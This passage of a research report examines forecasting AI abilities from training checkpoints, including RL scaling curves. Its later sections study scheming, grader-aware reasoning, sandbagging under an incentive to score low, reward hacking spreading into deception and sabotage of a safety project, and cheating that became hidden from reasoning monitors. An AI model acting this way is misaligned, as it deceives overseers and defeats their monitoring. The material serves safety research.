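A forecaster also cannot simply extrapolate the weights themselves and test the predicted model. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, examined how well recent changes in the weights predicted the next few checkpoints in Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. The large weight matrices, which perform most of the computation, were mostly unpredictable even a few checkpoints ahead, apart from small, shifting groups of weights.

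### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

All these methods rely on measured scores, which can change even when the model hasn't improved. Some of this variation comes from the choice of test questions. If a model's true success rate is p, its score on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). At a success rate of 35% on 200 questions, that is 3.4 percentage points, enough to hide a slow improvement. Using more questions reduces this error, and using the same questions for every checkpoint removes much of it from comparisons.

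Some of the variation in a checkpoint's benchmark score comes from the model itself. Each training step shifts the weights slightly, so two checkpoints saved close together can answer some questions differently even though neither is better overall. Adding more questions of the same kind won't remove this effect entirely. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured it across 30 benchmarks using 375 open models. They defined noise as the variation in a model's score between nearby training steps, and signal as how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones. When they used smaller models' scores to forecast those of larger models, the errors were smaller on benchmarks with less noise.

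The study offers three remedies. A tester can replace accuracy with a smoother measure, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. They can also drop the noisiest parts of a large benchmark, which can make the total score more reliable even though it covers fewer questions. Finally, they can average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints. If the noise in each score is independent, averaging four scores halves the noise.

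Averaging scores across checkpoints can delay the detection of a dangerous ability. If a score jumps by 20 points between two checkpoints, an average of the last four scores will rise by only 5 points at first and won't show the full jump until three checkpoints later. A sensible compromise is to fit the forecast to averaged scores but retest after any single extreme result.

Comparisons between runs need similar care, because a later checkpoint is usually but not always a better guide than an earlier one. In one collection of 192 models that Städeli and colleagues studied, the ranking by accuracy after 10 passes through the data had a correlation of 0.81 with the final ranking. After 50 passes the correlation had fallen to 0.55, and it approached 1 only near the end of training.

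### How to report a forecast

A forecast is more useful to a manager deciding whether to continue a training run if it includes an interval, a lead time and a false-alarm rate, each with the track record that supports it. Without these, a forecast such as "the model will probably reach 85%" is of little use, because the manager can't tell how wrong the figure could be or how long the company has to act.

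The interval should include the uncertainty in both steps of the forecast. In the invented example, uncertainty about the loss alone might put the final score between 70% and 87%. The range is wider still if the second curve is based on only a few earlier models. The forecaster can check an interval only by making similar forecasts for past runs and counting how often the result fell inside. Ten successes out of ten would still leave some doubt, because a method that works only 75% of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of achieving that.

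Forecasts should give lead time in days as well as tokens. Suppose the developer treats a score of 50% as the alarm level, and training covers 100 billion tokens a day. The invented model first scores clearly above chance at 1,000 billion tokens and reaches 50% at about 1,700 billion, so the warning arrives about a week ahead. A full assessment takes around four weeks. Unless the developer slows or pauses the run, the model will be well past the alarm level before the assessors finish, even though the forecast was correct. An earlier warning would require a method that works while the score is still at chance.

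The false-alarm rate is the share of runs that set off a warning among those in which the ability never appears. It is easy to understate when there are few such runs. With no false alarms in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Howe had no false alarms in 33 blocked runs with the right rule for each language, which would put the limit at about 9% if the runs counted as one experiment.

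The reliability of a warning also depends on how common the ability is. If 10 of 100 training runs will produce a model with a dangerous ability, a method that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 90 will give 18 warnings, half of them false. The method may still be worth using if a false alarm leads only to a few weeks of testing, but it would be much less attractive if every warning meant abandoning a run.

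Forecasters should write down their forecasting rule before they have the results. Otherwise they can too easily choose whichever signal happened to move at the right time. Howe registered the rules and pass marks in advance, and several of the predictions failed, including one about how the loss would compare with the precursor. Developers could do the same with each large run by filing a forecast, with its interval, at an early checkpoint and publishing the result at the end. After a few runs, outsiders would have a record by which to judge the next forecast.

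### The dispute over loss as a yardstick

In late 2026, the use of loss to forecast ability became part of an argument about how to slow AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On this view, pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence by teaching it to predict a huge body of text, and later techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

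By Pachocki's account, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's chosen text, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a later model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This forecast from loss gives a level at which something important should happen but does not specify which abilities will appear there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making much the same complaint, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity.

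The first step is less reliable across generations of models than within one run. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same unpublished sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the older trend would have given a badly wrong forecast by the end of the year. A forecast within a run doesn't depend on that trend, but its second curve relies on earlier models, which become less useful as new runs reach lower losses.

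Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and so misses much of what makes a model capable, and because developers could game it. Kaplan adds that such a limit would push developers to get more from reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

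A model's capabilities can improve with little change in its developer's pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecaster relying on loss alone would have concluded that OpenAI's models hardly improved in that time.

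The link between loss and ability also shifts as post-training improves. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a broad capability index rose about half as fast over time as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading closed models. If it does, a curve that predicts a finished model's score from its loss will underestimate scores within a year or two, and forecasters will have to keep refitting it with recent models.

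Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among four difficulties that Pachocki's own post acknowledges. The other three are that perplexity is far removed from tests that could guide action, that it ignores progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. They also say that a developer could deliberately keep a model's perplexity high with little loss of ability, for example by training it never to use the letter Z. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, though worse than other ways of slowing development.

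The two companies disagree more about regulation than about forecasting. Both treat loss as informative about the pretrained model, and gaming is hardly a problem when a developer measures its model's loss on its own fixed text to plan its own tests. Loss is worth recording at every checkpoint for that purpose. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 arose after pretraining, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have predicted it.

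## Forecasting what reinforcement learning will add

A forecast from pretraining checkpoints doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, which gives current models much of their capability. A forecast from loss alone can even rank models in the wrong order. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's figures, lists a loss of about 0.876 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.902 for o3. Although a lower loss predicts a stronger model, GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, below o3's 149.

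Developers have been putting far more computation into RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more than tenfold increase from o1 to o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models and the growing focus on RL.

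### The saturating curve

Pretraining loss falls quickly and then ever more slowly. Success under RL usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Khatri's team therefore fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the computation spent on RL so far, here in GPU-hours (one processor working for one hour).
- R(C) is the model's average success rate after that much computation, on problems held out of training.
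- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the success rate the curve approaches as computation grows without limit.
- C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the rise is.

In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, sampling 16 answers to each. A curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours had a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed that curve closely. A fit to the whole run gave a ceiling of 65.5%. The difference is within the two-point margin of error they estimated by repeating a smaller run three times.

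The choice of curve mattered a great deal. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same half of the run, and 74% when fitted without the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours.

The forecast was easier than it sounds, though. The fitted values (about 10,900 GPU-hours for C_mid and 1.70 for B) imply that the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered a rise of about three percentage points in the score at most. The 16,000-hour runs were similar, since the standard recipe had made about 90% of its gain by 8,000 hours, where the fit ended. These results show that a fitted curve can predict the plateau once the run has passed the bend. They are much weaker evidence that it can do so from the steep part of the run, when a safety tester would most want a forecast.

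The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. When the team let the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first, but the fitted ceiling rose from 61% to 64.5%. A developer who makes such a change during a run has to fit the curve again.

The forecast also depends on the run remaining stable. In Khatri's smaller-batch runs, performance typically collapsed when 10 to 15% of answers hit the length limit, and it did not recover without intervention. Qi and colleagues saw a similar collapse in a much smaller model when its answers grew too long. A curve fitted to results from before the collapse would not have predicted it in either case.

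### How an early fit can mistake the ceiling

The table shows two invented curves for a model that starts RL with a success rate of 20%. One has a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. The other has a ceiling of 90%, a C_mid of 24,000 GPU-hours and a B of 0.92.

| GPU-hours of RL | Success rate, 60% ceiling | Success rate, 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.5% |
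| 4,000 | 31.4% | 31.3% |
| 8,000 | 37.8% | 38.7% |
| 16,000 | 44.6% | 48.5% |
| 64,000 | 54.6% | 69.8% |

Up to 4,000 GPU-hours, the curves differ by at most about 0.2 points. This difference is too small to detect on a test of 1,000 questions, so the forecaster can't tell which curve the run is on. If the developer's alarm level is 65%, one curve never reaches it and the other passes it before 64,000 GPU-hours.

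In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem because most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve. They gave up on estimating the ceiling and fitted a simpler rule, in which each tenfold increase in RL computation adds a fixed amount to the score. That rule can work over a limited range, but because it has no ceiling, it must eventually predict scores that are too high.

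Two real training runs show how hard it is to choose between the curves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an open model with 14 billion weights on maths problems and another on maths and code. They fitted both kinds of curve, one without a ceiling and one S-shaped, to the first 200 steps of each run. The two fits were often almost identical over that range. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The maths run stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed run levelled off on several tests, in line with the S-shaped curve. Forecasts were reliable for maths tests but much less so for coding and planning.

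### Starting RL from an unfinished model

All these curves start from a finished base model. Someone testing a pretraining checkpoint has to forecast the rest of pretraining and then the effect of RL on the result. Shen's team studied how the two stages interact by training small models on records of human chess games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

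For a given amount of RL, the pretraining loss predicted the final puzzle score well. Models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL. The same pattern appeared in checkpoints of a one-billion-weight language model, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of maths-related text. A trial RL run from an early checkpoint can therefore underestimate the finished model, because the checkpoint starts lower and gains less from the same training. A developer could do short RL runs from several checkpoints and extrapolate the starting score and the rate of improvement. However, these models were small, and the study did not use this method to forecast a large run.

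The effect of RL also depends on the pretraining text. Qi's team found that RL helped models more when they had first trained on more maths text, and that it could lower some scores when they had trained on none. A developer that saves its most relevant text for the end of pretraining will therefore learn little about the final result by running RL on a checkpoint from before that text is added.

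### Does RL add abilities or make them reliable?

Researchers disagree about where the gains from RL come from. To find out, they give the model many tries at each problem and count the problem as solved if any try succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If RL raises the rate to 60%, the model seems far more capable to someone who asks once, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries barely changes. Researchers call this sharpening, because training makes the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

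In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models from several families with versions trained using various current RL methods. The trained models did better when given few tries at a problem, but the base models often caught up when both had many. They concluded that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems the base models could.

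Average success can rise even while that reach shrinks. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after RL it solves five of them 90% of the time and the other five never. Its average success rate on one try rises from 10% to 45%, while the share of problems it solves within 256 tries falls from almost 100% to 50%. Qi's results have the same pattern. With more passes of RL, the model answered correctly more often on problems it could solve, but it solved fewer problems when given 16 tries per problem.

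Other researchers report that longer training produces solution strategies beyond those of the base model. According to Khatri and colleagues, *ProRL* (2025) found this after training a small model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. Shen's team examined individual chess moves and found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones.

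Cheng and colleagues found that training a model on maths raised its success on one try but usually reduced the number of maths problems it solved in 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the same model's success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries. Across six tests, about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, though 16 answers are too few to show that the base model could never have used it.

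Solving more problems after RL does not prove that a model gained a new ability, as Cheng's team points out. The base model might use a valid strategy only once in 100,000 tries, so a test of 1,024 tries would almost certainly miss it. If RL on related problems then makes that strategy common, it will look new even though the base model already had it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher success within 256 tries across three model families, but its method includes guidance from a teacher on the hardest problems, so some of the new reasoning may have come from the teacher.

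The evidence favours sharpening for problems that the base model already solves fairly often, but it does not rule out larger changes for problems the model rarely solves, which matter most for forecasting a dangerous ability.

### What many tries can tell a tester

If RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, a tester can estimate what the finished model will be able to do by giving a base checkpoint many tries at each task before RL begins. Even one real success in 256 tries is a warning that RL could make that ability reliable. If RL can also build new abilities, the finished model may succeed at a task the checkpoint failed on every try. The same is true if the checkpoint had the ability but succeeded too rarely for the test to detect it, so whether RL builds new abilities makes little difference to how cautious a developer should be.

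The number of tries limits what the test can find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs about 3/p tries, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds. For an ability that works once in 1,000 tries, that is roughly 3,000. An RL run makes far more tries than this. In Cheng's runs, each step produced 8,192 answers, or about 1.6 million over the first 200 steps. Training can therefore find and reward successes that a test of a few hundred tries would miss.

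The tasks also need answers that are hard to guess. On a four-option question, ten random guesses have a 94% chance of including the right answer. Breaking into a test server is a better task because a model is very unlikely to do it by luck.

It also helps to test the steps of a task separately. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes combining such tests with many attempts at the whole task. The table shows the possible results in simplified form.

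| Whole task, many tries | Separate steps | Likely effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Some successes | Mostly succeed | Makes success more reliable |
| No successes | Mostly succeed | May teach the model to combine the steps, if training produces some complete successes |
| No successes | Some fail | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |
| Some successes | Some fail | Unclear, because the step tests may be faulty or the model may be using another method |

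Qu's experiments with three small models support the second row. Models that performed every step reliably could still fail to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution. After a modest amount of training on complete solutions, RL led to large gains. A dangerous ability could therefore appear late because a developer added a few worked examples, even if earlier RL had not improved it.

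Brief fine-tuning helps reveal what a checkpoint knows, but it can be a poor guide to what RL will add. Qu cites a finding that models that scored better after fine-tuning on examples sometimes ended up worse than lower-scoring models after identical RL. Success within many tries and loss on held-out examples were both much better predictors.

### Predicting which problems will improve

A tester may also want to know which tasks will become easy. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, studied this with 18 training runs, most of them by other groups, on two Qwen base models with 1.5 billion weights each. One had already been trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model, and the other specialised in maths. Duan selected competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in at most about 10% of tries, and measured how much each run raised the success rate on each problem.

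Independent runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems. Duan compared the average gains from two halves of the runs and estimated from their agreement that a perfect predictor of what the runs had in common would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the average gain. But this common part explained only 28% of the variation in a single run's gains for one base model and 36% for the other. Gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25, so what RL improves depends heavily on the base model.

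Duan then held out one run at a time and tried to predict its gains. The best predictor was a checkpoint already trained from the same base model, which did better than any signal from the base model itself, such as its success rate or the probability it gave to a correct solution. The table gives the correlations.

| Predictor of a new run's gains | R1-trained Qwen | R1-trained Qwen, separate baselines | Maths Qwen | Maths Qwen, separate baselines |
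|---|---|---|---|---|
| One existing trained checkpoint | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Success rate of a larger model | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Best signal from the base model | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The columns with separate baselines are a stricter test. A gain is the success rate after training minus the success rate before it. If Duan used the same estimate of the earlier rate for both runs, any error in that estimate would shift both gains in the same direction and make them look more alike. Using a separate sample of the base model's answers for each run removes that effect.

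Even the best of these correlations is modest. A correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27% of the variation in how the problems rank, and 0.37 for about 14%. A developer could use such a prediction to choose which tasks to watch first, but not to rule out any task. Using more runs improves the prediction up to a point. For the R1-trained model, the correlation rose from 0.54 with one other run to 0.66 with four, but was only 0.67 with seven.

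Safety testers usually care more about how well the finished model will do than about how much it will improve, and Duan found final success easier to predict. Signals available before training accounted for 54% and 58% of the predictable variation in final success on the two models, compared with 30% and 24% for improvement. But Duan excluded problems that the base model never solved, where a new ability would be most surprising.

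The method also needs an existing trained checkpoint, which a developer doesn't have when it trains a new base model for the first time. A short RL branch from a pretraining checkpoint might work as a substitute, but this is untested because Duan compared runs that all started from the same finished base model.

### Long tasks and dangerous capabilities

Nearly all of this evidence comes from problems with answers that a computer can check, mostly in maths. Khatri and colleagues left RL on agent tasks, which involve many rounds of action, to future work. Their method would need far more compute on long tasks, because each point on their curve took 16,000 answers. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. At that length, one point on the curve would take 16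 billion tokens, and giving a checkpoint 256 tries at a single task would take 256 million.

Long tasks also give the model little to learn from. Oxford AIGI calculates that the model receives less than one bit of information from a million-token attempt if the only feedback is whether the attempt succeeded. Developers can give credit for partial progress, but a curve fitted to partial credit may not predict when the model will complete the whole task.

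None of these studies forecast a dangerous capability in a frontier model. That would be harder than forecasting success on held-out maths problems, because the dangerous ability may develop as a side effect of training on something else, and such effects are difficult to predict. When Cheng's team trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same maths problems, the models' scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside maths. A developer could therefore forecast its model's maths score accurately and still not know whether the same training will make the model better at breaking into networks. To find out, the developer has to test that ability directly as the run continues.

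## Finding tendencies that show during training and may be hidden at the end

A model's abilities mostly grow during training, so a thorough test of the finished model will usually find them. But a model may also develop a tendency, such as cheating on its training tasks or reasoning about who is grading it, and then stop showing any sign of it before training ends. Later training may have removed the tendency itself or only the evidence of it. Researchers often can't tell which happened by testing the final model, but they sometimes can by testing a series of earlier checkpoints.

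### The detectability argument

The fullest case for examining earlier checkpoints is Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July by an organisation that tests AI models for deception. It concerns scheming, which Apollo defines as an AI covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend while deliberately hiding its intentions or abilities from them. Isolated lapses don't count. The model would have to pursue fairly stable goals across many separate tasks, and Apollo worries mainly about goals ambitious enough that people could lose control of it. The argument runs as follows:

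1. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is both competently covert and hard to read. It is competently covert if it judges well when to misbehave and does nothing blatant while its developers can see. It is hard to read if they don't understand its reasoning well enough to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances. If either condition fails, testers can find solid evidence.
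2. A model that becomes a schemer during RL would be bad at it to begin with. It would sometimes misjudge when it was being watched, and it would have to work through its plans in its written reasoning.
3. Further training could remove both signs. Penalties for blatant misbehaviour would make the model more cautious, and its plans might no longer appear in the text.
4. There may therefore be a period during the run when testers could detect the scheming, even if no test of the final model would.

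According to an appendix to the argument, the evidence in a model's written reasoning might fade for three reasons. First, with practice, a model may no longer need to write out a familiar line of thought, and developers often penalise long reasoning. Second, training a model to give polite and harmless answers may also change the style of its reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning. Third, a developer who discovers alarming reasoning has an incentive to train it away.

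The author is "very uncertain" that scheming is much easier to detect during training. The appendix gives a more than about 50% chance that scheming would be detectable at some point in training and then much harder to detect at the end. It expresses less confidence that the model's written reasoning would fade than that the model would grow more cautious. Apollo also acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge in real use, so it isn't clear how to test for one. The available evidence concerns milder tendencies that a schemer would probably share.

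The claim that a schemer must be both covert and hard to read is close to true by definition, but it assumes the tester has enough time and access. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's testers had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of those days. Under such conditions, a model could pass without being especially covert or hard to read.

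### Reasoning about graders and tests

Apollo expects a new strategy to appear in a model's written reasoning first. The most detailed public evidence comes from a March 2026 OpenAI post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who studied checkpoints from the part of o3's RL that built up its abilities, before any safety training. They looked for metagaming, their term for reasoning about scoring or supervision outside the task's scenario. A model is metagaming if its reasoning considers whether a hidden test will check its work, even if no such test exists.

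Some of the tests measured alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On these, the share of answers in which the model recognised that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although it had not trained on any such tests. On tests of ability, this share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

On one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning barely changed, so the rise wasn't simply a result of the model writing more. On another, OpenAI told the model that it was being tested and that a high score would block its release. References to the test became much more common over the run, but not when OpenAI reversed the rule so that a low score would block release. The increase therefore depended on whether the model had a reason to score badly.

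These results partly support Apollo's expectation, because a new kind of reasoning appeared in the text as training went on. But misbehaviour didn't increase with it on every test. In one test that OpenAI examined closely, the rate of misaligned actions ended about where it started. OpenAI also couldn't tell from the reasoning why the model misbehaved. A schemer's motives might be just as unclear at the stage when Apollo expects them to be easy to read. OpenAI stresses that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

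Evidence from other developers supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its training tasks for reward, and this sometimes affected its behaviour. Apollo also lists an October 2026 paper on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that sometimes considers how its actions in training will shape its future behaviour. This is closer to what we would expect from the argument, since a schemer would want to protect its goals from training.

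All this depends on models reasoning in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning. Apollo assumes in its appendix that developers avoid fully replacing text with internal reasoning of this kind. If they do fully replace it, a scheming model could be hard to read from the start, and earlier checkpoints would reveal much less.

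### What safety training changed in o3

OpenAI compared a late checkpoint from the same part of o3's training with the released version, which had since gone through safety training. The table shows how often the model's reasoning included metagaming.

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify records | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
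| Incentive to score badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Misbehaviour on the records test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about oversight. The other two tests show that safety training doesn't reliably hide metagaming. In the test with an incentive to score badly, misbehaviour also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%, so testing the final model was enough to find the problem.

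Højmark's team, from Apollo and OpenAI, developed a test that doesn't rely on what a model writes. It measures reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. The team takes two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tunes each on invented articles and textbooks. In one set, graders prefer a particular way of writing a repeated operation in Python, called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leaders prefer an ordinary loop. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. The team then gives both copies the same programming tasks and calculates

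grader gap = r₁ − r₂

where r₁ is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions rather than loops, and r₂ is how often the second does. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero means that the model doesn't favour either side. Using two opposed copies matters because a single copy might use more list comprehensions simply after reading so much about them, or because it assumed that users wanted them too.

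Across checkpoints of o3's RL training, the grader gap tended to grow, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, stayed fairly flat and near zero. The team then tested honesty instead of the coding preference. The early checkpoint was about equally honest whether or not the grader favored honesty, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

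To check the method, the researchers applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat. This version's average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, but which had learned the habit less strongly, changed far less.

This is good evidence that RL strengthened the tendency in o3, and not just the habit of writing about it. However, the checkpoints came from before safety training, so the study doesn't show whether the tendency survived in the released model. The study also looks for only one motive, reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes this as one of a family of motives that would all do well in training, and says there is no special reason to expect it over the others. A tester who tracked only attention to graders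 could miss the other motives.

### When learning to cheat spreads

Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it can lead to much broader misbehaviour, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own RL that they knew it could exploit. Its results on a range of tests for other misbehaviour worsened at about the same time as it learned to cheat, although the training had not rewarded those behaviours. The model reasoned deceptively about half the time when asked about its goals, and it tried to undermine a safety project in about 12% of cases when working on the project's code.

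Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when working as an agent. A tester who ran only conversational tests would have concluded that the problem was solved, but testing the same final model on agent tasks would have revealed the misbehaviour. Anthropic also found that the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared if the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, so the amount of cheating at a checkpoint is not a reliable measure of how much the model misbehaves in other ways.

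Later work suggests that the spread is possible but far from certain. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments with open models and found that they consistently learned to cheat. The models then misbehaved seriously on some tests, but not often, and not consistently across all the tests. OpenAI ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3's checkpoints and found no emergent misalignment. This is weak evidence against the effect, because o3 had very rarely cheated successfully during that part of its training.

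Some of the replication's runs used a common setting that penalises a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. These models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The setting was not designed to hide anything, so an ordinary training choice can make a model's reasoning misleading, much as Apollo predicts in its appendix.

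### The Google training error

In October 2026, Google reported that it had accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The visible signs of cheating declined, while the cheating itself appeared to increase (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model.

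Over that run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by terms associated with cheating, fell by 61%, while features of its answers associated with cheating rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model cheated in 100 answers at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to the number of such answers. Silent cheating would then have risen from about 11 answers to 46, while openly acknowledged cheating fell from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, open cheating fell by only a tenth, and much of the 61% drop came from the model using fewer of the telltale terms. A monitor that counted those terms would have recorded a large improvement while cheating rose by about a quarter.

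Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is also weak evidence against Apollo's idea that practice alone makes reasoning fade from the text, although a small run may be too short to show that effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the error as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

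A similar mistake at OpenAI seems to have done less damage. During some of the RL for its recent models, the AI graders that helped set the reward accidentally scored the models' written reasoning. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and an outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed. So exposing reasoning to a grader doesn't always make it uninformative, and the effect may depend on how strongly the reward favours hiding something.

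### When a clean final model is enough

If the final model is harmless, it may not matter what its earlier versions did. Apollo accepts this in its appendix for any behaviour that is easy to bring out. If a checkpoint often used racial slurs halfway through training, the developer can test whether the released model still does. If it doesn't, the earlier slurs have no bearing on the danger of using the released model. The same is true of most behaviour a user would notice, and of many dangerous abilities, provided that testers try at least as hard as attackers would.

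A model's training history is useful when a claim about the final model is hard to check directly but was easier to check during training. Apollo's main example is scheming, because a scheming model would be trying to pass the test. Another is a secret loyalty, where someone has trained a model to favour one party without telling anyone else. A tester would have to guess what triggers the loyalty or detect a slight bias across thousands of answers, but the training data would probably contain direct evidence of it. A developer could also lock an ability behind a secret phrase, which would appear in the training data too.

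Earlier checkpoints may also be safer to examine. If a model develops a dangerous tendency before it can act on it, testers could study the tendency at that stage with less risk than in the finished model.

Researchers would have much less reason to study a model's training history if they could read its goals directly from its internal activity. According to the appendix, that would largely solve the problem of detecting schemers. A more practical problem is that many models misbehave for a while and then genuinely improve. Treating every temporary fault as a sign of hidden danger would produce many false alarms, so Apollo treats a rise and fall in ordinary faults, such as deceiving users or ignoring instructions, as weaker evidence of scheming.

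### Reading a series of checkpoints

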